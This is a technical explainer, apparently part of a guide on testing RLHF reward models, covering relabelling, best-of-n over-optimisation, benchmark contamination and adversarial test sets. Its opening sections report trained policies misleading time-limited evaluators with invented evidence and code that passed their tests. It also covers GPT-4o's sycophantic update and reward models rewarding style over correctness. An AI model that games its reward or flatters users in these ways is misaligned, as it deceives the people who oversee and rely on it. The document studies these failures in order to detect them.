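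| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators put in as much effort as before. They used the full three minutes on the passages and spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs than on the earlier ones. The trained policy invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. Its programs were also harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own tests. One wrong program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set.

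But the question-answering experiments had a serious flaw. Researchers who later examined the code found that it cut each passage to 482 tokens before giving it to the policy, so the policy usually couldn't have worked out the answer. The reward model received none of the passage. When the researchers reran the Chatbot Arena version, the policy gave the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. Without the information it needed to answer, the policy could raise its score only by arguing better.

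They then used a newer model, had it reason before answering, and gave the full passage to both that model and the reward model. Accuracy after training rose to about 70%, compared with about 50% in the original study. When they removed most of the text again, accuracy fell considerably, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return, so the change of model or prompt also mattered. The original team replied that many developers shorten inputs, and that hiding the passage imitates human judges who have no time to read it.

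The critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF has this effect, and makes the size of the effect a poor guide to other training runs. The human measurements still stand, because evaluators did accept more wrong answers from the trained policies. The critique also applies less to the programming result, although the code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions and nobody has rerun that experiment with the fault fixed. When Wen and colleagues trained policies on true correctness instead, those policies misled evaluators far less often.

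A developer should check whether the reward model receives the information needed to detect a fault, such as the source document or the result of running the code. A reward model that lacks this information can still match the choices of annotators who never looked at it.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern without that set-up. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses earned the top rating, but misleading language also increased. On political questions, vague "weasel words" rose by about 9.8% and paltering (using true statements to mislead) by 4.1%.

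### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure of this kind was an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that OpenAI released on April 24 and 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update got through the company's tests.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

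Before the release, the offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small share of users who received the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. But some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were mostly concerned about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and no test required for release measured it. OpenAI released the model on the strength of the positive results and later called this the wrong decision. It changed the model's instructions on the Sunday after the release and began restoring the previous version on the Monday.

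The A/B test was a weak check because it measured nearly the same thing as the new reward. Thumbs-up ratings were part of the reward, and the company also looked at them in the test, along with side-by-side preferences and usage. If users reward flattery, the reward and the test share that error, just as a reward model and its annotators can. The account gives no figures and calls its explanation an early assessment, so we can't tell from it how much the thumbs-up ratings contributed.

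Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good, give more weight to hands-on testing, and try releasing models early to users who volunteer to give feedback. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, also promised changes to training and to the model's system prompt.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

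Some reward models explain their verdicts, and as the earlier comparison with human critiques showed, a right verdict can come with a flawed explanation.

In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two reward models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, on three test sets. They called a correct verdict "spuriously correct" if the model's explanation didn't name the main reason given in a reference explanation.

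| | RRM-32B | Qwen3-14B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HelpSteer3: correct verdicts | 74.7% | 74.1% |
| Share of these that were spurious | 59.0% | 40.0% |
| RewardBench 2: correct verdicts | 88.5% | 87.9% |
| Share of these that were spurious | 36.7% | 20.1% |
| Chatbot Arena votes: correct verdicts | 65.1% | 65.2% |
| Share of these that were spurious | 62.4% | 36.9% |

Agreement rates would have given a developer no reason to choose between RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B. But RRM-32B gave both the right verdict and the right reason on only 30.6% of the HelpSteer3 pairs, compared with 44.5% for Qwen3-14B. Lai and colleagues then used each model to train a copy of the same small policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved on tests of general ability, science, coding and instruction-following, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

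The explanations may have predicted this, but the evidence has several weaknesses. Google's Gemini 3 Pro both produced the reference explanations and graded the reward models against them. For HelpSteer3, it merged human comments into explanations, but for the other two test sets it was told only which response had won and had to infer why. Its own explanations had the lowest spurious rate of any model, at 5.6% on HelpSteer3, which may partly reflect a preference for its own way of reasoning. The human check of its grading covered only 53 explanations, all by Qwen3-14B. The paper also acknowledges that a pair can have several good reasons for the same verdict.

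The link to training results is also less certain than it looks. Across what appear to be seven reward models, the share of pairs with both the right verdict and the right reason correlated at 0.95 with the trained policy's average score, compared with 0.37 for the agreement rate on HelpSteer3. That is a very small sample, and two of the models were the paper's own, trained to give the expected reasons. Some closer comparisons show the opposite pattern. Training Qwen3-14B only to match labels raised its spurious rate from 40.0% to 46.9%, yet the policy trained with it scored 59.4 on average, slightly above the 59.1 achieved with the original Qwen3-14B.

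*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoided one of these weaknesses by using reasons that human annotators had written. GPT-5 split those reasons into separate points, and another AI model counted how many of them each judge had named. Replacing the second model hardly changed the scores. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini had similar agreement rates, but o3-mini's score for matching the human reasons was almost 50% lower.

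In one example, a user asked for short advertisements with a limit of 100, which the annotators took to mean characters. Only the better response kept to the limit. The judges o3 and o3-mini both chose it, but o3 checked the advertisements against the limit, while o3-mini credited the response for its label, "Under 100 Characters". A response that carried the label but broke the limit might well have fooled both o3-mini and a hurried annotator.

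The reason a reward model gives for a verdict may not be what caused it. The model could mark a response down for a factual error but give an explanation that covers only the formatting, or it could learn to produce good explanations for verdicts that it reaches in some other way. To test whether a verdict depends on a feature cited in the explanation, such as bullet points, researchers can rewrite the response without that feature and compare the verdicts.

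### Relabelling a sample with better-placed judges

The most practical way to find hidden faults is to have better-placed judges relabel a random sample of test pairs. The developer then calculates how often the reward model agrees with the old labels and how often it agrees with the new ones.

Suppose careful judges relabel 300 pairs and overturn 45 of the original labels. Two reward models might compare like this:

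| | Reward model A | Reward model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement with the original labels | 225 (75%) | 210 (70%) |
| Overturned pairs where it matched the old label | 39 | 12 |
| Overturned pairs where it matched the new label | 6 | 33 |
| Agreement with the new labels | 192 (64%) | 231 (77%) |

Only the overturned pairs can change the agreement rate. Model A loses 39 successes and gains 6, so its rate falls by 11 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4. With 100 pairs and the same proportions, the margin would be about 7.

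The number of overturned labels is not enough to show that annotators missed hidden faults. InstructGPT's annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so another ordinary annotator would also have overturned about 27% of the labels. The better evidence is how often the reward model matches the new label on the overturned pairs. If the original annotators had made random slips, the reward model should match the new label about as often as it is right elsewhere. Model B does, matching it on 73% of the overturned pairs. Model A matches it on only 13%, so it has probably learned to make the annotators' mistakes.

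Better-placed judges can have more time, more expertise or better tools. Time mattered a lot in the reading task of Wen and colleagues' experiment, where groups of three to five people with no time limit had set the reference answers. Evaluators with three minutes misjudged 41% to 43% of the answers the policies gave before training, which is little better than the 50% expected from guessing. Tools matter too. In the pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, while the reference set had 34 per problem.

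The judges shouldn't see the original label or the reward model's score, since either could sway them. Asking the original annotators to confirm their choices is not a good substitute. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's recorded preferences between texts, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. Wu also found that corrupting between a sixth and a third of the training labels halved the strength of the reward signal but hardly changed the usual pairwise accuracy. The relabelling is therefore still needed when the agreement rate is steady.

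A list of errors to look for will help judges find faults, but it can also change what they value. When Hosking and colleagues asked people to mark specific errors before rating a response, those errors were more strongly related to the overall rating. As with length, the developer should decide on the standard before giving judges the list. Judges should also write down the fault behind each overturned label so that a second judge can check it. "The report says 12%, not 21%" is easy to confirm, but "The tone is a bit cold" may only reflect a difference in taste, so the developer should count such cases separately.

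## Checking whether the test pairs resemble what the reward model will score

Relabelling corrects the labels on the test pairs but doesn't change which pairs are in the test. Those pairs usually come from the same collection as the training data, and the policy will soon produce responses unlike any in that collection.

People usually make a test set by shuffling the preference pairs and holding back perhaps 10% of them. If the dataset has five pairs per prompt, 99.99% of the held-out pairs will have a prompt that the reward model also saw in training. Keeping all the pairs for a prompt on the same side of the split solves that problem, but the same language models still wrote the responses in both sets, and the same people judged them. A random split gives a fair estimate of agreement on more pairs of the same kind, but little information about other kinds. For InstructGPT's reward models,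 agreement fell by 2.8 points when only the annotators changed.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes how, in the classic setup, the reward model and the policy start from the same distribution of responses, and the policy's responses drift away from it as training proceeds. They drift towards whatever the reward model scores highest, which includes both excellent responses and responses that it overrates.

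### A 1% fault and 98% agreement

Take again the fault that appears in 1% of a policy's responses and always gets the top score. Suppose that the reward model ranks all other responses perfectly and that every test label is correct. The agreement rate is then about 98%. This is what best-of-n does with that reward model:

| n | Selected response is faulty | Selected response beats a random one |
| --- | --- | --- |
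| 1 | 1% | 50% |
| 4 | 4% | 77% |
| 16 | 15% | 80% |
| 64 | 47% | 52% |
| 100 | 63% | 37% |
| 256 | 92% | 8% |

Selection helps at first, because the reward model ranks sound responses well. Beyond about n = 70, users would be better off with a response picked at random. Rarer faults only delay the problem: a fault in one response out of 10,000 lowers the agreement rate by 0.02 percentage points, yet 63% of best-of-10,000 selections would have it.

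With real annotators, even the 1% fault would be hard to detect from the agreement rate. On 1,000 pairs with 75% agreement, the margin of error is about 2.7 points, which is more than the 2 points by which the fault could change the rate. Someone who read 20 best-of-100 selections would find the fault in about 13 of them.

In reinforcement learning, it also matters how much higher responses with the fault score than the others. When training penalises drift from the original model, the optimal policy gives each response its original probability multiplied by e^(score/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) uses this formula to describe the shift from the data a reward model learns from to the responses an optimised policy emphasises. If responses with the fault score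 one point more than all the others, and the others all score the same, the faulty responses' share rises from 1% to 7% when β is 0.5, to 60% when β is 0.2 and to over 99% when β is 0.1.

Actual training may stop well short of that solution. Shang and colleagues prove, for a simplified policy, that errors on sufficiently rare responses barely affect the result of training over a limited time, because each response influences the update in proportion to its probability. But the probability below which this is guaranteed shrinks exponentially as training gets longer. The best-of-100 figure therefore doesn't carry over directly to reinforcement learning, where a fault that would affect a long run could have little effect on a short one.

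### Why a low average error is not enough

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) generalizes the 1% example. It measures a reward model by ε², the model's average squared error on responses from the original policy. Best-of-n can select any response at most n times as often as the policy writes it. The average squared error on the selected responses can therefore be up to nε², and the average error up to √(nε²).

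Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1, and the reward model is off by a full point on 1% of responses and exact on the rest. Then ε² is 0.01, and the limit on the average error is 0.2 for best-of-4, 0.5 for best-of-25 and 1 for best-of-100. A limit of 1 guarantees nothing, because it spans the whole scale. Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases the loss does grow at about this rate.

The theorem assumes that true quality has a fixed range, that the n responses are independent draws from the original policy, and that ε² is the error for the prompt in question. It describes the worst case, so many reward models will do better. If sound responses are worth 1 and faulty ones 0, the 1% fault lowers average quality by only 0.04 at n = 4 and 0.63 at n = 100. An agreement rate offers less protection than ε², because it doesn't measure how large the errors are.

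Huang and colleagues also propose a different selection method that limits how heavily it favours high-scoring responses the policy rarely writes. Its guarantee doesn't weaken as n grows. On school mathematics problems, ordinary best-of-n first raised accuracy and then lowered it as n grew, while the new method largely avoided the decline.

Where the errors fall matters as much as how many there are. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, analyse reward models that reverse the order of the best responses or of the worst. Their formulas are for reinforcement learning, but best-of-64 shows the same effect:

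| Reward model | Agreement with correct labels | Average quality percentile of the selected response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ranks everything correctly | 100% | 98.5 |
| Reverses the order of the best 10% | 99% | 91.5 |
| Reverses the order of the worst 90% | 19% | 98.4 |

The model with 19% agreement is nearly perfect for picking the best of 64 responses, because a set that size almost always includes one from the best 10%, and the model ranks those correctly. No real reward model is this odd, but a developer can still calculate agreement separately for pairs in which both responses are good.

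Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, connect the agreement rate to n directly. For problems with checkable answers, a reward model's accuracy on right-versus-wrong pairs determines whether best-of-2 beats a single attempt. For large n, the result depends on whether right or wrong answers get the most extreme scores. If both sets of scores follow normal distributions, and wrong answers score lower on average but vary more, the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at about:

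n = exp((difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²))

Suppose two reward models both score right answers one point higher than wrong ones on average. The first model's scores have a standard deviation of 1 for both right and wrong answers, while the second's have a standard deviation of 0.8 for right answers and 1.17 for wrong ones. Both models are correct on 76% of right-versus-wrong pairs. Accuracy keeps rising with n under the first model, but under the second, wrong answers catch up at around n = 39 and accuracy eventually falls towards zero.

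This pattern occurs in good reward models. Yano and colleagues tested six top-ranked models from RewardBench 2 on a large set of mathematics and programming problems, with 10,000 responses to each problem. Right answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, and in some settings accuracy fell as n grew.

### Over-optimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurement of this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model to define true quality. They labelled 100,000 pairs with it and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90% of them. They then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score. The gold labels were right by definition, so annotator error can't explain anything that went wrong.

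They measured the strength of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when the new policy writes the same responses with the same probabilities as the original, and grows as the two differ. For best-of-n it has a simple formula:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

That gives 0.2 for best-of-2, 3.6 for best-of-100 and 10.0 for best-of-60,000. With d = √KL, the gold score followed these curves, where α and β are constants fitted to each reward model:

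Best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n curve peaks at 1.00 near n = 150 and falls to 0.66 by n = 60,000. The proxy's score keeps rising, so a developer who watches only that score will not see the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

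Larger proxy reward models and more training data raised the gold scores. Larger policies gained less from optimisation but didn't over-optimise more. Proxies with the same loss on held-out pairs seemed to withstand best-of-1,000 sampling about equally well, whether they reached that loss through size or data, which is weak evidence in favour of held-out tests. But these proxies all came from one model family and learned from one source of labels, and comparisons of held-out loss are safest under those conditions.

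Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to responses moving outside the reward model's training distribution. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. Real training can also fail because the labels differ from what people want, which their experiment leaves out.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, so dropping the reward model doesn't prevent over-optimisation. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that over-optimisation doesn't occur if a reward model's errors are independent of true quality and extreme errors are rare enough. The reward models it examined had few extreme scores, so it suggests the decline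 Gao and colleagues saw came from errors correlated with low quality.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) worked out in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and tested best-of-n up to 8,192. The highest achievable gain grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to that quantity, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 25%. The KL divergence a developer can safely allow also grows only with the logarithm of the data. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the law with human preferences or by training a policy.

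A reward can remain reliable as the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) calibrated an AI judge's probabilities on answers by four language models, froze the judge, and used it to train a fifth model. The paper checked all 25,600 responses in each run against an answer key that the judge never saw. The judge's average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy, and the gap between them stayed flat throughout training. The policy was small and its answers were checkable, so the result may not hold for longer training or open-ended tasks.

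### Test prompts that leak into training

Test pairs can also overlap with the training data. Lambert explains that developers scrape training data from websites that host public benchmarks, and that people paste benchmark questions into chatbots whose logs later become training data. UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, contained prompts from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Researchers found the overlap by searching for identical runs of eight words. Such a search misses paraphrases and can miss a mathematics problem whose numbers have been changed, though training on that problem may still teach the model the form of the answer.

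*RewardBench* (2024) reused prompts from existing benchmarks and warned that some reward models might have trained on two of them, AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) reports that its preference dataset had 5,402 contaminated prompts, which matched 673 prompts in RewardBench. A cleaned version still had 445 contaminated prompts, which matched 460. When the team retrained its reward models on the cleaned data with the same settings, their scores went up.

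Overlap is therefore a reason to distrust a score, but it doesn't prove the score is too high. A shared prompt may come with different responses or a bad label. The cleaning was also incomplete, since two-thirds of the affected RewardBench prompts still had a match.

A developer can overfit to a benchmark without training on any of it. Suppose a team builds 50 versions of a reward model, each of which would agree with the labels 75% of the time in the long run, and tests them all on 1,000 pairs. If their results vary independently, the best will score about 78% by luck, but it will score about 75% on new pairs. Versions of one model tend to get the same pairs right and wrong, which makes the effect smaller, but a public leaderboard may compare hundreds of models over several years.

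Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 partly to avoid these problems. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts were unreleased questions from real chatbot users, and the team checked that the prompts didn't overlap with 20 common evaluations. Twenty language models and some human writers supplied the responses. On average, reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench.

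Leakage can't explain the whole drop, because the task is also harder. RewardBench asks for the better of two responses, while most of RewardBench 2 asks for the one correct response among four, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. A reward model that is right on 90% of two-way comparisons would pick the correct response over three wrong ones 73% of the time if the comparisons were independent. They aren't independent, because a correct response with a high score tends to win all three. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread, the figure is about 78%. The format alone could account for a drop of 12 to 17 points. Malik and colleagues also chose difficult subjects, such as following precise instructions.

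Comparing groups of models gives better evidence of overfitting. Malik and colleagues trained their own models without tuning them to RewardBench 2. Scores on RewardBench and RewardBench 2 were less closely related for outside models than for these, which they read as a possible sign that outside developers had tuned their models to the first version. New prompts protect against this only temporarily, because anyone can train on them once the benchmark is public.

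### Better splits, fresh labels and optimisation curves

The cheapest improvement is to split existing data by group instead of at random:

| Kept out of training | What the test estimates | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One source of prompts | Agreement on unfamiliar requests | Less variety in the training data |
| One response-writing model | Agreement on unfamiliar writing | Needs a record of which model wrote what |
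| Some annotators | Agreement with new people | Needs annotator identities; loses their labels |
| The most recent months | Agreement after topics and models change | Leaves out the most relevant data |

None of these splits needs new labels, but each needs its own training run. The developer can train the final reward model on all the data afterwards. A fall from 76% on a random split to 68% on an unfamiliar model's responses might only mean that those responses are harder to compare. To check, the developer can train a second reward model, include other responses by that model in the training data, and test both reward models on the same pairs. If the second scores 75%, most of the fall comes from unfamiliarity.

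Even an unfamiliar model is an imperfect stand-in for the optimised policy, because its responses weren't selected to score well with this reward model. The direct test is to have people label the policy's current outputs. At the 60 pence per pair that Hosking and colleagues paid, collecting three labels on each of 1,000 pairs would cost £1,800 in wages and take about 140 hours. Those workers missed most factual errors, so labels that catch hidden faults would cost more. The labels also go out of date as the policy changes. For tasks with an answer key, like those in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, a program can check every output at almost no cost.

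Besides testing the reward model on fresh labels, a developer can retrain it on them and continue. Zhang and colleagues call this the standard remedy for over-optimisation, though a costly and slow one. Gao and colleagues estimated from their reinforcement learning curve that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds βd ln k to the final gold score. Going from one round to four therefore helps as much as going from four to sixteen. They assumed that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, without testing either assumption.

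The developer should also report results at several strengths of optimisation, as in the table for the 1% fault. One way is to draw 256 responses to each of 200 prompts, score them all, and take the top-scoring response among the first 4, 16, 64 and 256. Judges then compare each selected response with a random response to the same prompt. That makes 800 comparisons, or 2,400 labels if three judges make each comparison. The margin of error at each strength is about 7 points, which is small enough to detect a fall from 80% to 52%. Over-optimisation begins where the judges' preference for the selected response stops rising while its score keeps rising.

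A developer can't use a best-of-n curve to determine exactly when to stop reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of optimisation, so the gold score peaks at a different divergence for each method. The two methods' curves matched better when plotted against the proxy's score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher gold score before declining. The curve also can't reveal faults too rare to appear among 256 responses, so a developer has to find those by deliberately searching for the reward model's worst errors.

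## Building and reading an adversarially selected test set

A developer who wants to find a reward model's worst errors can build an adversarially selected test set. It contains pairs that someone wrote, altered or picked because reward models are likely to fail on them. The two answers about the train journey would belong in one, because the better-looking answer gives the wrong time. A few hundred such pairs can expose a fault that hardly changes the ordinary agreement rate. But the score is easy to misread, and its meaning depends on how people chose the pairs.

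### Writing and altering pairs

Researchers can write the attractive wrong answer themselves. Zeng, Yu and colleagues did this in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023) for LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs in which one response follows the instruction and the other doesn't. For the largest group of adversarial pairs, they combined a weak model's answer to an instruction with a stronger writer's answer to a similar but different instruction. The second answer is polished but addresses the wrong question. For the train question, it might be a neat guide to finding cheap tickets.

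They also collected eight verdicts on each pair from evaluators built on ChatGPT, and discarded the pair if most of the verdicts were right. They then read the remaining pairs and corrected or removed faulty ones. As a check, experts who hadn't helped build the set judged 80 of the pairs, with two experts per pair, and agreed 94% of the time. The right answers are therefore fairly clear to a careful reader.

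Two reward models from AlpacaFarm preferred the correct response in 68% and 70% of the 100 LLMBar pairs that came from existing data, but in only 31% and 38% of the adversarial pairs. Choosing at random would give about 50%, so a result well below that means the model gives higher rewards to something in the wrong responses.

RewardBench later took most of the pairs in its "Chat Hard" category from LLMBar. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained six reward models with nine billion parameters each, which scored between 59% and 72% on that category.

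In many LLMBar pairs, a weaker model wrote the right answer, so a reward model could do well by preferring weaker writing. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) mostly avoided this problem by having GPT-4o write both the right and the wrong response, though an uncensored model wrote the harmful responses in the safety pairs. The wrong responses contain small errors. In one example, a public reward model gave a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat a score of 4.48. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered its score only to 4.47. Adding a vague clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence then raised its score to 4.66.

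RM-Bench has more than 1,300 prompts on chat, mathematics, coding and safety. Each prompt has a right response and a wrong one, both written in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with headings and lists. Comparing every right version with every wrong version gives nine comparisons per prompt. The right response has the more elaborate style in three "easy" comparisons, the styles match in three "normal" ones, and the wrong response has the more elaborate style in three "hard" ones, which are conflict pairs.

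| | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A rule that always picks the more elaborate style | 100% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward (2024) | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 69.5% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct (2024) | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 64.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, standard design (2026) | 79.1% | 60.2% | 34.7% | 58.0% |
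| Phi-3.5-mini, AdaJudge design (2026) | 92.2% | 66.0% | 21.1% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, AdaJudge design (2026) | 93.5% | 76.8% | 43.0% | 71.1% |

A reward model that ignored style would have the same score in all three columns. Skywork had the best average of the nearly 40 models in the 2024 study, but it scored 42 points lower on hard comparisons than on easy ones. Log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), give a rough measure of how much style matters. Skywork's log-odds of picking the right response are 1.08 when the styles match, 2.09 when style favours the right response and −0.14 when it favours the wrong one. Style therefore shifts the log-odds by about 1.11 on average, about as much as correctness does.

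The hard score can mislead too. SOLAR has the best hard score in the table, but it does worse on easy comparisons than on hard ones, so it seems to prefer plain answers.

The 2026 rows come from *AdaJudge* (Miao, Liang and Du, 2026), which proposes a new way for a reward model to combine information from different parts of a response. The design raised Phi-3.5-mini's average score by nearly 2 points but lowered its hard score by almost 14. A developer who looked only at the average would have missed that the model had become much more dependent on style.

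More recent scores look better partly because they are averaged differently. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, September 2026) tested five public reward models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Their hard scores range from 45% to 60%, much higher than most of the 2024 results. But RM-Bench gives each of its four subjects equal weight, while the 2026 study gives each prompt equal weight, and a third of the prompts are about safety, where all five models do best. RM-Mistral-7B appears in both studies, scoring 34.9% in 2024 and 44.6% in 2026. With equal weight for each subject, the five models score between 38% and 55%. The 55% still shows some progress, because it belongs to a Skywork model about a fifth of the size of the one in the table. Larger reward models may do better.

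Researchers can also alter pairs in ways that shouldn't change which response is better. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 such edits to pairs from RewardBench, including paraphrases, typing errors and extra quotation marks around the text. Unlike the rewriting experiments described earlier, which measured the effect of one feature, these edits test whether the reward model's preference stays the same.

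In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, every right response puts its final answer in a typeset box, while every wrong response puts it under the heading "Answer". When the researchers swapped the two formats, one reward model's accuracy fell from above 95% to 73%. The model had partly been recognising the format, so its original score overstated its mathematical skill.

The edits also changed how reward models ranked. Of seven leading models that output scores, the one with the highest original accuracy lost first place under 18 of the 28 edits. Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. It was less accurate than a model with standard training on the original chat pairs from RewardBench (90.5% against 93.6%) but more accurate on the edited pairs (82.6% against 78.3%), so a developer with only the original pairs would have chosen the less robust model.

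Srivastava and colleagues reconstructed the test because its creators had not released it. Three of their reward models scored 81% to 85% on RewardBench but 60% to 68% on the edited pairs.

Some of these apparent failures may not be errors by the reward model, because the paraphrases may have changed the meaning. A language model wrote them, and Wu and colleagues made only small-scale manual checks that the meaning had stayed the same. Other edits are unlikely in ordinary use, such as adding the comment "bad" to every line of a correct program and "good" to every line of a wrong one. However, a policy could learn to write "good" beside its code if that raised its reward.

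### Picking pairs that already exist

A developer can also find conflict pairs without any new text by filtering human votes. *BIASREDUCER* built a test set called Arena-StyleConflict this way. It started with a public collection of 140,000 Arena votes and kept English, single-turn, non-coding questions with a clear winner. It then sampled 1,000 pairs in which the losing response was at least 1.3 times as long as the winner and had at least as much formatting. Four of the five reward models agreed with the voters on only 20% to 36% of these pairs, and the fifth agreed on 51%.

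Even a perfect reward model would probably score well below 100% on this set, because the filter picks pairs by how people voted and so includes voting mistakes. In the earlier example of voters who are right 80% of the time, a perfect reward model agreed with only 67% of the votes that the shorter response won. The paper describes no further check of the labels. But voting mistakes alone are unlikely to explain scores as low as 20% to 36%.

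A rule that always picks the shorter response would score 100%, so the set can't distinguish a reward model that scores content well from one that penalizes long answers. The same paper edits reward models to reduce their reliance on features such as length, which raised their average on this set from 33% to 51%. Some of that gain could come from a new bias toward short answers, although the researchers limited how much accuracy each edit could lose on ordinary pairs. A better test would also include pairs in which voters preferred the longer response. RM-Bench's easy comparisons provide a similar check on its hard ones.

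The most direct method is to examine the responses that the reward model scores highest. A developer who has sampled 256 responses to each of 200 prompts for an optimisation curve can give the top-scoring response for each prompt to careful judges. When the judges reject a response, the developer pairs it with a sound one that scored lower.

Suppose the judges reject 30 of the 200. The developer chose these 30 pairs because the reward model gets them wrong, so its score of 0% on the set is uninformative. Bowman and Dahl (2021) point out in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that any model that makes errors could face a test consisting entirely of them. The rejection rate of 15%, with a margin of error of about 5 points, is useful because it estimates how often best-of-256 would give users a faulty response to prompts like these. The 30 pairs are also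 useful for testing the next version of the reward model.

Srivastava and colleagues use a related filter to choose training data. They generate new pairs and keep those that a baseline reward model ranks incorrectly or with low confidence. A developer who trains on such pairs needs separate ones for testing.

### From a conflict score to overall accuracy

A low score on conflict pairs shows that a failure exists, but not how often it will occur in use. For that, the developer also needs to know what share of real pairs are conflict pairs:

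Overall accuracy = (share of conflict pairs × accuracy on them) + (share of other pairs × accuracy on them)

If 10% of pairs in real use are conflict pairs, and the reward model is right on 45% of those and 85% of the rest, its overall accuracy is 0.10 × 45% + 0.90 × 85% = 81%. Its accuracy would be about 84% if conflict pairs made up 2% of real use, and 73% if they made up 30%.

The developer can estimate the share of conflict pairs by having careful judges examine a random sample of real pairs. If they find 30 conflict pairs among 300, the estimate is 10%, with a margin of error of about 3.4 points. Overall accuracy would then be between 80% and 82%, before allowing for uncertainty in the other two figures. The share can also change during training if the policy learns to write more attractive wrong answers.

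This calculation helps in choosing between reward models. Suppose a second model is right on 60% of conflict pairs but only 84% of the others. If conflict pairs make up 10% of use, its overall accuracy is 81.6%, slightly higher than the original model's 81%. The second model is more accurate overall when conflict pairs make up more than 6.25% of use, and less accurate below that.

The formula works only if the conflict pairs in the test are typical of those in real use, and filtering usually makes them harder. Suppose the reward model would be right on 650 of 1,000 typical conflict pairs. The developer discards 400 pairs because another model finds them easy, and the reward model would be right on 380 of those. It is right on 270 of the remaining 600, or 45%. With that 45%, the formula gives an overall accuracy of 81%, but the correct figure is 83%. A developer who wants to estimate overall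 accuracy should keep a random sample of conflict pairs from before the filtering.

### When most disagreements are label errors

Another way to look for a reward model's errors is to collect the pairs on which it disagrees with the human label. But the label may be the one that is wrong. Suppose a developer has 10,000 pairs, the reward model is wrong on 5% of them, and the labels are wrong on 10%, with independent errors:

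| | Label right | Label wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward model right | 8,550 | 950 |
| Reward model wrong | 450 | 50 |

The reward model disagrees with the label on 950 + 450 = 1,400 pairs, and 950 of these, or 68%, are label errors. A developer who used these pairs as a test set without checking the labels would score the reward model at 0%, although it is right on about two-thirds of them. Training the model on those labels would teach it mistakes it currently avoids.

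This problem gets worse as the reward model improves. If the model were wrong on only 1% of pairs, it would disagree with the labels on 990 + 90 = 1,080 pairs, and 92% of those would be label errors.

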